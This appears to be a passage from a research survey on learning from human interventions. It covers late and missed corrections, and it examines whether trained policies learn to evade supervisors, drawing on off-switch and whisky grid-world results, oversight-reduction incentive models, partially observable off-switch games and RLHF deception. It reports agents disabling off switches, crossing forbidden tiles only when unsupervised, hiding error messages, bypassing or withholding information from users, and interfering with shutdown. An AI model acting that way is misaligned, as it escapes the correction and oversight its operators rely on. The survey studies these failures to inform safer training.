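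People supervising simulated cars sometimes intervened late without being prompted to. They did not always react in time, and sometimes they saw the car drifting but waited to see if it would recover. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

To measure the harm from late interventions, Zhu and colleagues used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on corrections from a program, with the same amount of correction data for each length of delay. The average score was 4,165 when the program intervened promptly, 3,714 with moderate delays and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections worsen HG-DAgger's tendency to produce policies that can recover from errors but don't avoid them.

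### Trust and differences between supervisors

How quickly people intervene also depends on what they expect of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm place 64 blocks. The robot's planned movements would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% for the rest. All of them believed the robot was learning from their corrections, although it was not.

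People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it more and correct it later. When the robot's motion made its goal easy to read, people corrected the good robot with an average of 16% of its path remaining, compared with 4% for the poor one. They also interrupted 9.8% of the good robot's successes and 2.0% of the poor robot's. The researchers suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

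The results for missed failures are harder to interpret because two of the published measures appear to have swapped labels. As published, people missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures and 2.8% of the good robot's, and failures made up 4.1% of the poor robot's uncorrected trials and 7.1% of the good robot's. But each person with the poor robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. A person who missed 11.3% of the failures would leave about five failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so failures would make up about 26% of uncorrected trials, not 4.1%.

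Swapping the two measures makes the figures fit the trial counts for both robots. With the measures swapped, people missed 7.1% of the good robot's failures and 4.1% of the poor robot's, as over-trust would produce. The same people could be quick to correct visible flaws in a good robot and still overlook a larger share of its failures than of a poor robot's.

Misses were more common in the first half of the session than in the second, so there was no sign of fatigue. But the sessions lasted only about an hour, much shorter than a working shift.

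People also differ in how they supervise. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with an AI agent that operates a web browser. Some intervened often and alternated control with the agent. A second group made brief corrections and handed control back, while a third stepped in late and finished the task themselves. A fourth group never intervened in the recorded data.

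People's reasons for intervening also varied. They stepped in when the agent made errors or repeated itself, when a website was too difficult for it, or when its actions made them realise they had a preference they had not stated. In the last case, the agent's action may have been reasonable given its instructions, and a penalty would teach it the wrong lesson about those instructions.

Supervisors' decisions to intervene are hard to predict. Guo and colleagues measured predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions. Their best model, fine-tuned on the recorded interventions, scored 0.30, only slightly better than the 0.26 from predicting an intervention at every step.

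### How a missed intervention becomes false approval

When a supervisor misses a mistake, the log looks the same as if they had approved of it. Sirius then trains the policy to imitate the mistake along with the robot's other ordinary actions, and EIL trains its cost to stay below the threshold for acceptable behaviour. RLIF gives it a reward of 0, the same as a good action. MILE may treat it as evidence that the supervisor would have done much the same. Missed interventions also keep PVP's bound on violations from falling once takeovers become rare.

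A late intervention can have the same effect. If EIL labels the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and the supervisor takes over 32 steps after the mistake, EIL treats the mistake as approved and labels only later steps as bad.

How far silence misleads the learner depends on the robot as well as the supervisor. If f is the share of attempts that would fail, m is the share of failures the supervisor misses and u is the share of successes they interrupt, the share of uncorrected attempts that are failures is

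fm / (fm + (1 − f)(1 − u)).

With the swapped figures from the block-placing study, this is about 11% for the poor robot and 3% for the good one. People missed a smaller share of the poor robot's failures, but it failed so often that their silence was much less reliable. Wang and colleagues advise engineers to be more cautious about silence when the robot is competent, but on this reading of their data, engineers should be more cautious when the robot is poor.

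Zhu and colleagues found that mistaking a supervisor's silence for approval can ruin a policy. On a simulated highway with real human supervisors, every test drive by a policy trained with EIL ended in a crash or another serious driving error. A policy trained with HG-DAgger, which ignores silence, failed in 85% of drives. EIL's cost function set costs too low because it treated the steps before the blamed period as good, although some of them had led to late interventions.

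In their own method, supervisors rate how late each intervention was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had happened or that they could not prevent. The software then learns costs by comparing stretches of driving. If one supervisor stepped in at level 3 during one stretch, and another who would have stepped in at level 1 did not intervene during a different stretch, the first stretch must have been worse. If the levels are reversed, the software makes no comparison, so an inattentive supervisor's silence has less effect on the learned costs.

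This method reduced the failure rate on the highway to 34%. The rate was 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' own ratings with the levels they had asked the supervisors to aim for. It was 50% without the additional unsupervised drives, in which the software labelled failures automatically. At a simulated intersection, where other cars often crashed and blocked the road, the method failed in 40% of drives, compared with 45% for HG-DAgger.

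## Whether trained policies learn to evade their supervisors

A policy can reduce interventions by making fewer mistakes, or by making mistakes that its supervisor is less likely to notice or stop. The second is evasion, and someone who only counts interventions cannot tell it from real improvement. A policy can learn evasion without planning it, because trial and error strengthens any behaviour that raises the learner's score. For example, the agent that got past HIRL's Blocker in Road Runner came across a gap in the Blocker's training and kept using it. Whether a policy learns evasion depends largely on what the learning algorithm calculates after someone overrides an action.

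### When the chosen action does not run

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies whether policies learn to evade their supervisors, using the modified-action Markov decision process. This model extends the standard Markov decision process with a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without overrides, this probability equals π(a | s).

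For an operator with intervention strategy φ who substitutes actions from a policy πᴴ, the function is

P(a | π, s) = π(a | s) · (1 − φ(s, a)) + πᴴ(a | s) · Σ π(b | s) φ(s, b),

where the sum runs over every action b that the robot might propose. Suppose the robot proposes the shortcut 30% of the time, and the operator stops it 80% of those times and always substitutes the long route. The shortcut then runs on only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of decisions.

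P can also depend on the whole policy. A supervisor might first run the policy in simulation and let the robot work only if the policy behaves well there. The model also covers changes that no supervisor makes, such as when a damaged motor turns some commands into others. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which refines the model, makes explicit that the policy's choice of action can depend on the current state but not on whether an override will follow.

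### Two incentives

Langlois and Everitt ask when a learning algorithm has an incentive to avoid overrides, meaning that avoiding them would raise the quantity it maximises. One kind, a state incentive, favours moving to states where overrides interfere less, such as places with weaker oversight. The other, a policy incentive, favours changing the policy so that it does not trigger an override in the current state. Such a change could be harmless, as when a robot picks an action that a safety filter allows, but it could also produce a policy that merely looks good to an inspector.

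They derive both incentives from a causal diagram. The override rule affects the reward directly, by changing which actions run. It may also affect the reward indirectly, because a learner trained under a different rule may learn a different policy. If the learned policy does not depend on the rule, neither incentive exists.

### What each objective responds to

Evolution strategies, the simplest case, try many variants of a policy and move toward those with higher total reward, without working out which action earned it. Overrides change the total, so the highest-scoring policy fully accounts for them, and both incentives exist. Langlois and Everitt call this objective "reward maximisation".

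Q-learning has a different objective, Bellman optimality. Its target does not depend on which action is executed next, so Langlois and Everitt can extend Orseau and Armstrong's result on safe interruptibility to any rule that changes only the executed action, including one based on inspecting the whole policy.

Sarsa comes in two versions. Virtual Sarsa works like Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa and also ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa computes its target from the next action that ran, so the value of reaching a state includes the effect of overrides there. But it credits each result to the action that ran, so the result of an override doesn't count against the action it replaced. Empirical Sarsa therefore accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one.

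| Objective | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach these solutions if they store Q values in a table and every action continues to be executed in every state. Overrides can break the second condition, and no exploration rule guarantees it in every case.

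Empirical Sarsa may have no solution. In one example, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy would choose action 3 every time. As long as the policy sometimes chooses action 1, action 3 has the highest value, so training pushes the policy toward always choosing action 3. Once it does, the supervisor starts overriding it. With γ at 0.9, action 3 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so action 1 has the higher value again.

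### A supervisor who inspects the policy in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small problem in which the reward has a loophole. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and this choice is randomly reversed 10% of the time. In simulation, the agent earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the loophole. In reality, it earns 2 and 3, respectively.

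Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the loophole there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task, which reduces its reward by 3. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs produced the same policy.

| Policy | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
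|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning assigns choosing reality a value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because its target uses the best action in the real task whether or not the supervisor would allow it. The supervisor then stops the agent every time it reaches the real task. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with the intended behaviour because of how the software broke ties, but training moved them to policies that earned less.

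Empirical Sarsa found the state with no supervisor. Only the evolution strategy learned to pass the inspection and then exploit the loophole in reality, and it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four despite their low reward, because their repeated failures make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. This assumes the supervisor's inspection catches the problem. Without inspection, these policies would exploit the loophole in reality too.

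### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two grid worlds from Leike and colleagues. In the first, the agent has to walk down a warehouse corridor to a goal worth 50, losing 1 per step. At one point on the way, a supervisor stops the agent half the time. A stopped agent stays there and keeps losing 1 per step until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button slightly out of the way disables the stops.

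If an uninterrupted trip earns about 40 and an interrupted one about −100, walking straight to the goal earns −30 on average. Pressing the button first earns nearly 40 every time, so an agent that maximises reward will press it.

In the second world, the agent passes a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way to the goal. If it drinks the whisky, random moves replace 90% of its later actions, so it takes much longer to reach the goal. Drinking represents an agent damaging itself. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and biased the random moves away from the goal.

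| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the four algorithms behaves well in both worlds. An algorithm that ignores overrides leaves the switch alone, but plans as if it could walk straight to the goal after drinking the whisky. An algorithm that accounts for overrides avoids the whisky but disables the switch. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests, as individual runs alternated between strategies in the off-switch world.

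Engineers can get both good results by logging the two kinds of change differently. If the software records the action that the policy proposed, Q-learning treats the whisky's effects as part of how the world responds to that action, and learns to avoid the whisky. Q-learning ignores the change if the software instead records the action that ran. A warehouse robot's log could therefore record the operator's action during a takeover, but the robot's own command when a worn motor distorts it. This method only works if the software can distinguish the two cases. It also fails if the change depends on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the policy in simulation.

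Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they learn on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Rainbow, which Leike and colleagues tested themselves, is another. It is off-policy, but it quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its targets added up rewards over three steps, so they had to limit it to one-step targets. The three-step rewards came from actions that had run, including the random ones. This suggests that an off-policy robot learner could also respond to takeovers if its targets add up rewards across them.

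### Why a penalty for stops changes the result

The indifference results apply only if an override changes which action runs but not the reward for each state and action. RLIF deliberately breaks this condition by giving a reward of −1 when the supervisor steps in. Q-learning still finds the best policy for the rewards it receives, but the best policy is now the one that leads to the fewest and latest interventions. With this penalty, Q-learning would have an incentive to disable an off switch that it would otherwise leave alone.

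Adding such a penalty to a task reward can teach a robot to behave differently when oversight is weak. In the earlier example, the long route was worth 0.73 and the shortcut 0.81 when collisions were rare. Suppose each stop subtracts 1 and changes nothing else. A day-shift operator who stops the shortcut 80% of the time lowers its value to 0.01, so the robot takes the long route. A night-shift operator who stops it 5% of the time lowers its value to 0.76, which is still more than the long route is worth. If its state includes the time of day, the robot therefore takes the shortcut at night, having correctly learned how often each operator intervenes but not that the shortcut is dangerous.

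When the only reward signal is a penalty for interventions, as in RLIF, a robot that never makes a mistake and one whose mistakes nobody sees both have a return of 0. This is another case of several policies avoiding interventions equally well. RIFT pulls the trained policy toward the prior policy, which should help if the prior did not depend on weak oversight.

Without the penalty, the policy would again be indifferent to being stopped, but it would learn nothing from the stops. Some methods limit the problem by controlling where the signal goes. Yin and colleagues' WHIRL keeps its takeover predictions out of the Q function, so a state with weak oversight does not gain value that could draw the robot toward it from several steps away. The design implies that the robot could still learn to prefer bad actions that its operator tends to miss, but Yin and colleagues did not test this.

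A stop can also reduce the learner's reward without an explicit penalty, as in the lander experiments when each stop ended the episode. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested this in a small simulated world where one network supervises another and the learner can switch its supervisor off. In the versions where a harmful proposal ended the learner's episode, the learner often switched off its supervisor in all five training runs once the reward for its own task reached 6, twice the reward for helping someone. This almost never happened when the supervisor corrected the learner instead. The experiment used exact calculations from a complete model of the world, so it provides little evidence about learning from limited experience. But it suggests that a robot has less reason to evade a takeover that lets it continue its work afterward than an emergency stop that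 ends the attempt.

### Tests with neural networks

In Leike and colleagues' off-switch test, Rainbow ignored the interruptions, but A2C learned to disable the switch. A2C is a deep-learning algorithm that adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it collects. It belongs to the policy-gradient family, as do many of the methods used to train language models.

Langlois and Everitt's theory does not cover this family. They tested one member, REINFORCE, on a choice among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The override rule favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the first two actions and earned −0.54. They leave an explanation to future work.

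Conrad and colleagues used a newer policy-gradient method, PPO, for their drones. PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it turned out better than expected. During an override, the software sets the advantage to 0, so PPO does not encourage or discourage an action the policy did not take. But the network that predicts future rewards still learns from the rewards received during overrides, which can affect the advantage of earlier actions. If certain states led to overrides that reduced rewards, the policy could learn to avoid those states, much as Empirical Sarsa does. The drone experiments could not reveal this, because the overrides in training came at random times that the policy could not influence.

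The closest test with language models is by Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They turned Leike and colleagues' grid worlds into text and trained models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one world, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the model's input shows whether one is present. Crossing the tile reduces the model's reward by 30 only if the supervisor is present. A separate score, which the model never receives, subtracts 30 for every crossing.

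Before training, all four models scored poorly on both measures, with no gap like the one that appeared later. Training raised the visible reward, the one shown to the models, well above the hidden score at every model size. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the visible reward and 10 on the hidden one. The largest model reached about 40 and 25, although its training stopped early for budget reasons. Prompts that encouraged exploration, finer credit for individual steps and a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem.

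Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a failure to explore, in which the model finds the short path and never discovers the safe one. But their averages suggest that the largest model usually avoided the tile when the supervisor was present and crossed it otherwise. Crossing in every unsupervised episode would produce the gap of 15, since 0.5 × 30 = 15. If the model had also crossed in every supervised episode, it would have incurred an average visible penalty of 15, so with a goal worth 50 it could not have averaged more than 35, yet it averaged 40. This calculation is not in their paper and relies on approximate averages, so a breakdown by type of episode would be a better test.

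The supervisor in this experiment only gave penalties, so nobody intervened. Çağatan and Zhao tested four existing models on the off-switch world without training them on it, and the one with the best safety score had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

No one appears to have published a test of whether a language model or a large robot policy learns to avoid oversight after being retrained on people's interventions. The nearest case from practice is Composer, which learned from live use how to avoid penalties in two ways before its developers corrected the reward. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

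Researchers have also tried to train indifference directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues with deep-learning agents in grid worlds. They measured neutrality as

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of an episode and the sum runs over the possible lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the longer one scores 0, and an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. A specially designed reward produced agents that were close to the best possible score for neutrality and also did their tasks well. This shows that training can remove a tendency to prolong episodes in simple worlds. But it does not help engineers who want a policy to learn from the stops.

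### Overrides as a cost to any goal

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal has a reason to reduce human oversight, almost regardless of what the goal is. Suppose the agent expects to achieve X* if nobody overrides it. If people override it with probability v and this costs it L on average, it expects to achieve

X* − vL.

If X* is 10, v is 0.1 and L is 8, this is 9.2. Halving v, the chance of an override, would raise it to 9.6, whether the goal is to deliver boxes or to write software.

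This gives the agent an incentive, but acting on it may not pay. Clark calculates the net gain from an attempt to reduce oversight as

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the chance of success, Δ is the expected loss that success would remove, c is the cost of trying, and p is the chance of provoking an intervention. The expected loss from ordinary oversight is d = vL, and the loss from a provoked intervention is d′. Suppose q is 0.5, Δ is 0.4, c is 0.05, p is 0.2 and d′ is 9. The result is 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.2 × 8.2 = −1.49, so complying is better. Reliable detection and a firm response therefore reduce the incentive to act, although Clark warns that this one-step calculation leaves out an agent that gradually weakens oversight.

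Clark also argues that a goal of promoting human welfare would not remove the incentive. Such a goal gives the agent a reason not to harm people in general, but the people who can override it may be a tiny share of the population. Under Clark's assumptions, their own loss of welfare can deter the agent from manipulating them only if

ρ ≥ N,

where ρ is their share of the population and N is the net gain from manipulating them, as a share of the whole goal. If 20,000 people oversaw a system meant to serve all of humanity, ρ would be about 2.5 in a million. The result does not hold if the goal includes people's control over the system as something valuable in itself.

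*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) argues that an agent that learned a random goal from those consistent with its training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The proof requires that the new situation never lead back to any state from training, so it does not cover a robot that keeps working in the same warehouse where operators have been stopping it.

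Both arguments are about agents that take future shutdowns into account when pursuing a goal. Trained policies may not all do this. In Langlois and Everitt's results, tabular Q-learning on an unchanged task reward ignores overrides completely. Clark notes, however, that such guarantees hold only for particular algorithms and only in the limit of long training.

Clark tested whether language models could derive the argument themselves. Clark gave eight models from different developers the premises without the paper's vocabulary, and six reached the full conclusion in most attempts. A single AI model scored the attempts. Clark acknowledges that being able to derive an incentive does not mean that a model has it or would act on it.

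The argument also assumes that the agent sees no benefit in being overridden. Suppose that in the example above, the overrides that lower the agent's return by 0.8 on average also prevent mistakes that would have lowered it by 1.5. Oversight then raises the agent's expected return by 0.7, so the agent has a reason to keep its supervisor. Clark accepts that the conclusion reverses in such cases, and also when the agent is uncertain about its goal and treats the supervisor's decisions as evidence about it, as in the off-switch game.

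## What happens when agent and supervisor know different things

In the off-switch game, deferring works well for the robot because the human knows what the action is worth, but real supervisors often know less. A warehouse robot with force sensors may detect that a shelf is giving way while the operator, watching on camera, sees nothing wrong. The operator still has information the robot lacks, such as how much a late delivery matters that day. When each side has only part of the information, always deferring can be a mistake even if the robot and operator have the same goals.

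### The partially observable off-switch game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to a human and an agent with different information. Each gets their own partial view of a randomly chosen state, then has the same choices as in the original game. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action ran. The game assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff, that the human reasons perfectly, and that both players know the rules.

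In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
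| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so a user with version 1.0 refuses and a user with version 2.0 agrees. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The gain comes from cases where the user has version 1.0 and the code is legacy, because the user would otherwise have refused useful code in case it was modern.

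The best assistant bypasses its off switch half the time, even though its interests don't conflict with the user's, because its requests carry information only if it sometimes acts without making one.

If the assistant could say which code it had, always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. The same holds if the human already knows everything relevant that the agent knows, as in the original game. But they also construct games with limited communication in which adding one possible message turns an agent that always defers into one that almost never does.

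### Why better-informed humans do not always help

It might seem that an agent should defer more to a human who knows more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about both types of code. The user agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 6/6 = 1. If the user sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and ask about code B, which the user refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked. The extra information helped both players but made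 the assistant ask less often.

With perfect reasoning, more information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can when the human ignores what a request implies. Suppose code A is worth −4, −2 and −2 on three versions, while code B is worth +3, +4 and −5. The assistant cancels code A itself and asks only about code B, but the user judges each request as if either code were equally likely. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, they agree on versions 1.0 and 1.1, where the average is slightly positive, and the payoff is 7/6. If they see the full number, the average for version 1.0 is −0.5, so they refuse code that would have been worth +3, and the payoff falls to 4/6. These numbers are only an illustration, but Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist and point out that an assistant could then have a reason to keep the user less informed.

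In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that an assistant with the human's own goals must sometimes hide information from the human, even when another action with the same effects would leave the human's view intact. One reason is that hiding something can itself be a signal, much like a request. Another is that a person who makes more mistakes with full information may choose better with less. In their experimental model, the assistant's incentive to hide information grew with how much private information it had.

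Garber and colleagues don't conclude that agents should bypass their supervisors whenever doing so raises the modelled payoff. That payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so designers may prefer an agent that defers more often than maximising it would require.

### A shelf that only the robot can inspect

In Tong's version of the Oversight Game, only the operator knows how much each outcome matters, and only the robot knows whether its proposal is hazardous. The game is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which actions don't affect the situation in the next round.

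In Tong's example, a robot arm proposes a fast, long-reach grasp of an item on a top shelf. Its cameras and force sensors have detected that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the shelf is sound | Probability if the bracket is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
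| Item falls | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Pick is 30% faster | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |

The grasp is therefore worth 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430 if the shelf is sound, and 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840 if the bracket is failing. The operator thinks a hazard has a probability of 0.30, so their estimate is

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49.

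Given that estimate, the operator would approve the grasp if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and probably brings down the stack. The robot and the operator want the same outcome, and each has responded sensibly to the other.

### Two thresholds

Tong calls this operator myopic, because they don't treat a request as evidence of danger. Like the user who ignored what a request implied, they judge the grasp by their prior belief. If q is their probability of a hazard, they expect

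430(1 − q) − 840q = 430 − 1,270q.

This is negative when q is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Overseeing costs nothing in the example, so the myopic operator oversees only when q is above that threshold. At q = 0.30, the operator is just below it and does not oversee.

Now suppose both know that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. Any request then raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 1. An operator with the values in the table stops the grasp and avoids a loss of 840. However, the robot isn't certain that the operator has those values. It gives a probability b = 0.5 to them and 0.5 to a second type of operator, who would want the grasp to go ahead even with the hazard. When there is a hazard, asking gains an average of

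840b − 100,

which is positive when b is above 100/840, or about 0.12. This is the threshold for the team optimum, the best result the two could achieve by agreeing on their rules in advance. The two thresholds apply to different beliefs: 0.34 is a probability that the shelf is dangerous, and 0.12 is a probability that the operator would mind.

A hazard occurs 30% of the time, so the gain from credible requests, averaged over all proposals, is

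0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

The hazard rate affects the size of this gain but not whether the robot should ask. If hazards occurred only 1% of the time, the average gain would be 3.2, and the robot should still ask each time it found one.

Making the robot ask every time would not solve the problem, because the operator could not tell from a request whether the bracket was failing or sound. An operator with the values in the table would approve every grasp, and the average result would be 49 − 100 = −51. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that ranks deference above its task, so it defers no matter what each side knows. Nayebi also proves that deference alone does not make the average outcome good. The design also requires everything the agent tells the human to be true, and a true message such as "the bracket is failing" would give the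 operator the information that a request alone lacks.

### The region of avoidable harm

Combining the two thresholds gives four cases for a robot that has found a hazard:

| | Operator's hazard estimate is 0.34 or less | Operator's hazard estimate is above 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's probability that the operator would mind is above 0.12 | Asks only if the operator treats requests as warnings | Asks in any case |
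| Robot's probability is below 0.12 | Does not ask | Does not ask |

The upper left cell is where harm is avoidable. The robot knows the action is harmful, and stopping it would justify asking, but a myopic operator would not intervene.

Making a robot safer can move it into this region and lower the average payoff. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.40 and the operator knows it. They expect 430 − 508 = −78 from trusting the robot, so they oversee when asked. The robot therefore asks about each hazard, and the operator stops it. For an operator with the values in the table, the average payoff is 0.60 × 430 − 0.40 × 100 = 218. If engineers then cut the hazard rate to 0.30, the operator starts to trust the robot, the robot stops asking, and the average falls to 49. This comparison is not in Tong's paper, but it follows from the same payoffs. An operator who relaxes as a robot improves may lose more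 from the remaining hazards than they gain from the improvement.

### Learning over repeated rounds

Tong also considers a robot and operator who keep working together while the hazard persists, so a robot that makes a dangerous proposal today makes the same one tomorrow. The region of avoidable harm stays the same, but the operator's beliefs can move out of it in two ways.

The first way is to watch outcomes. Stacks never topple and items never fall when the shelf is sound, so a single accident proves that there is a hazard. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a failing bracket, and seeing one raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 0.46. In this example, one hazardous grasp is always enough to bring that probability above 0.34, at an average cost of 840.

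Less visible harm takes longer to learn about. Tong shows that the expected number of rounds lies between

L/η and (L + M)/η,

where L is how far the operator's log-odds (the logarithm of q/(1 − q)) must rise to reach the threshold, η is the average rise per round, and M is the largest rise that a single outcome can cause. Suppose the only visible sign is an alarm that sounds in 2% of hazardous retrievals and 1% of safe ones, and the thresholds stay the same. Then L is about 0.18, η about 0.0039 and M about 0.69, so the operator would need between about 45 and 220 rounds on average. The robot would be doing harm in all of them.

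The second way is signalling, in which the robot asks whenever there is a hazard, even though it expects the operator to approve the first time. Tong assumes that the operator takes the request into account only from the next round, when they know the hazard is real and start to oversee. The robot incurs a penalty of 100 for a request that doesn't prevent the first harmful grasp. If b is above 0.12/γ, where γ is the discount factor, signalling is better than never asking. This threshold is about 0.13 when γ is 0.9. Tong does not work out whether signalling is better than waiting for the operator to learn from outcomes.

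The operator approves everything until their belief crosses the threshold. Until then, the robot receives no overrides and learns nothing about what the operator values, so b stays at 0.5.

### What the log teaches the next policy

The models of Tong and of Garber and colleagues suggest a problem for engineers who retrain a policy on the interventions of a supervisor who can't see the hazard. The robot's underlying policy never changes in Tong's game, and Garber and colleagues don't study retraining, so what follows is an inference from their models and from how the learning methods work.

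Suppose a log contains 1,000 fast retrievals, 300 of them from failing shelves, and the operator approved them all. RLIF, EIL and Sirius would treat the 300 hazardous ones as approved, just as they would after a missed intervention. But an operator who watched every second would produce the same log, so inattention and slow reactions are not the cause here. If the robot asked first, the log may even contain an explicit approval for each hazardous grasp.

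A more suspicious operator would not fix the labels. Someone whose estimate is above 0.34, and who has the power to stop the robot at any time, might halt every fast retrieval. Sound and failing shelves would then get the same penalty. In terms of the intervention strategy, if states s₁ and s₂ look the same to the operator, then

φ(s₁, a) = φ(s₂, a),

and more data of this kind can't separate them, even if the robot's sensors can. Reinforcement learning could still tell them apart if the hazard led to visible trouble that the operator later stopped, because it passes penalties back to earlier actions. Damage that nobody discovers until after the shift leaves no such penalty.

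The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of attempts and a program learns a reward from their choices. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when evaluators see only part of each attempt, training favours the policies that look best to them. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide error messages.

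In the warehouse example, the fast grasp would score +49 by the operator's judgement, and leaving the item alone would score 0. Training on that judgement would favour the grasp even when the shelf is failing, where the grasp is worth −840.

Lang and colleagues also tested a learner that was given what a simulated evaluator had seen and believed. It found the best policy in three of four cases, while the ordinary method found it in none. In the fourth case, the evaluator's choices were consistent with more than one reward, so information about the evaluator's beliefs was not enough to find the best policy.

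*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes giving the program that learns the reward only the evaluator's observations. This simpler precaution is for cases where the evaluator understands everything they see but doesn't see everything. In the warehouse, the program would learn the operator's approval from the camera image without the force readings. It could not then learn that the operator approves of failing brackets, but it would not learn that they are dangerous either.

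Information the supervisor lacks has to come from someone or something that can inspect the full record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model, the monitor, to read everything a language agent did and report deception. A separate verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward if the evidence supports the report. The method reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative in role-playing tasks, and it still worked when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. A similar monitor could read a robot's force sensors, but the tests covered deceptive text agents, not physical hazards or human interventions.

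### Lasting damage, false alarms and real operators

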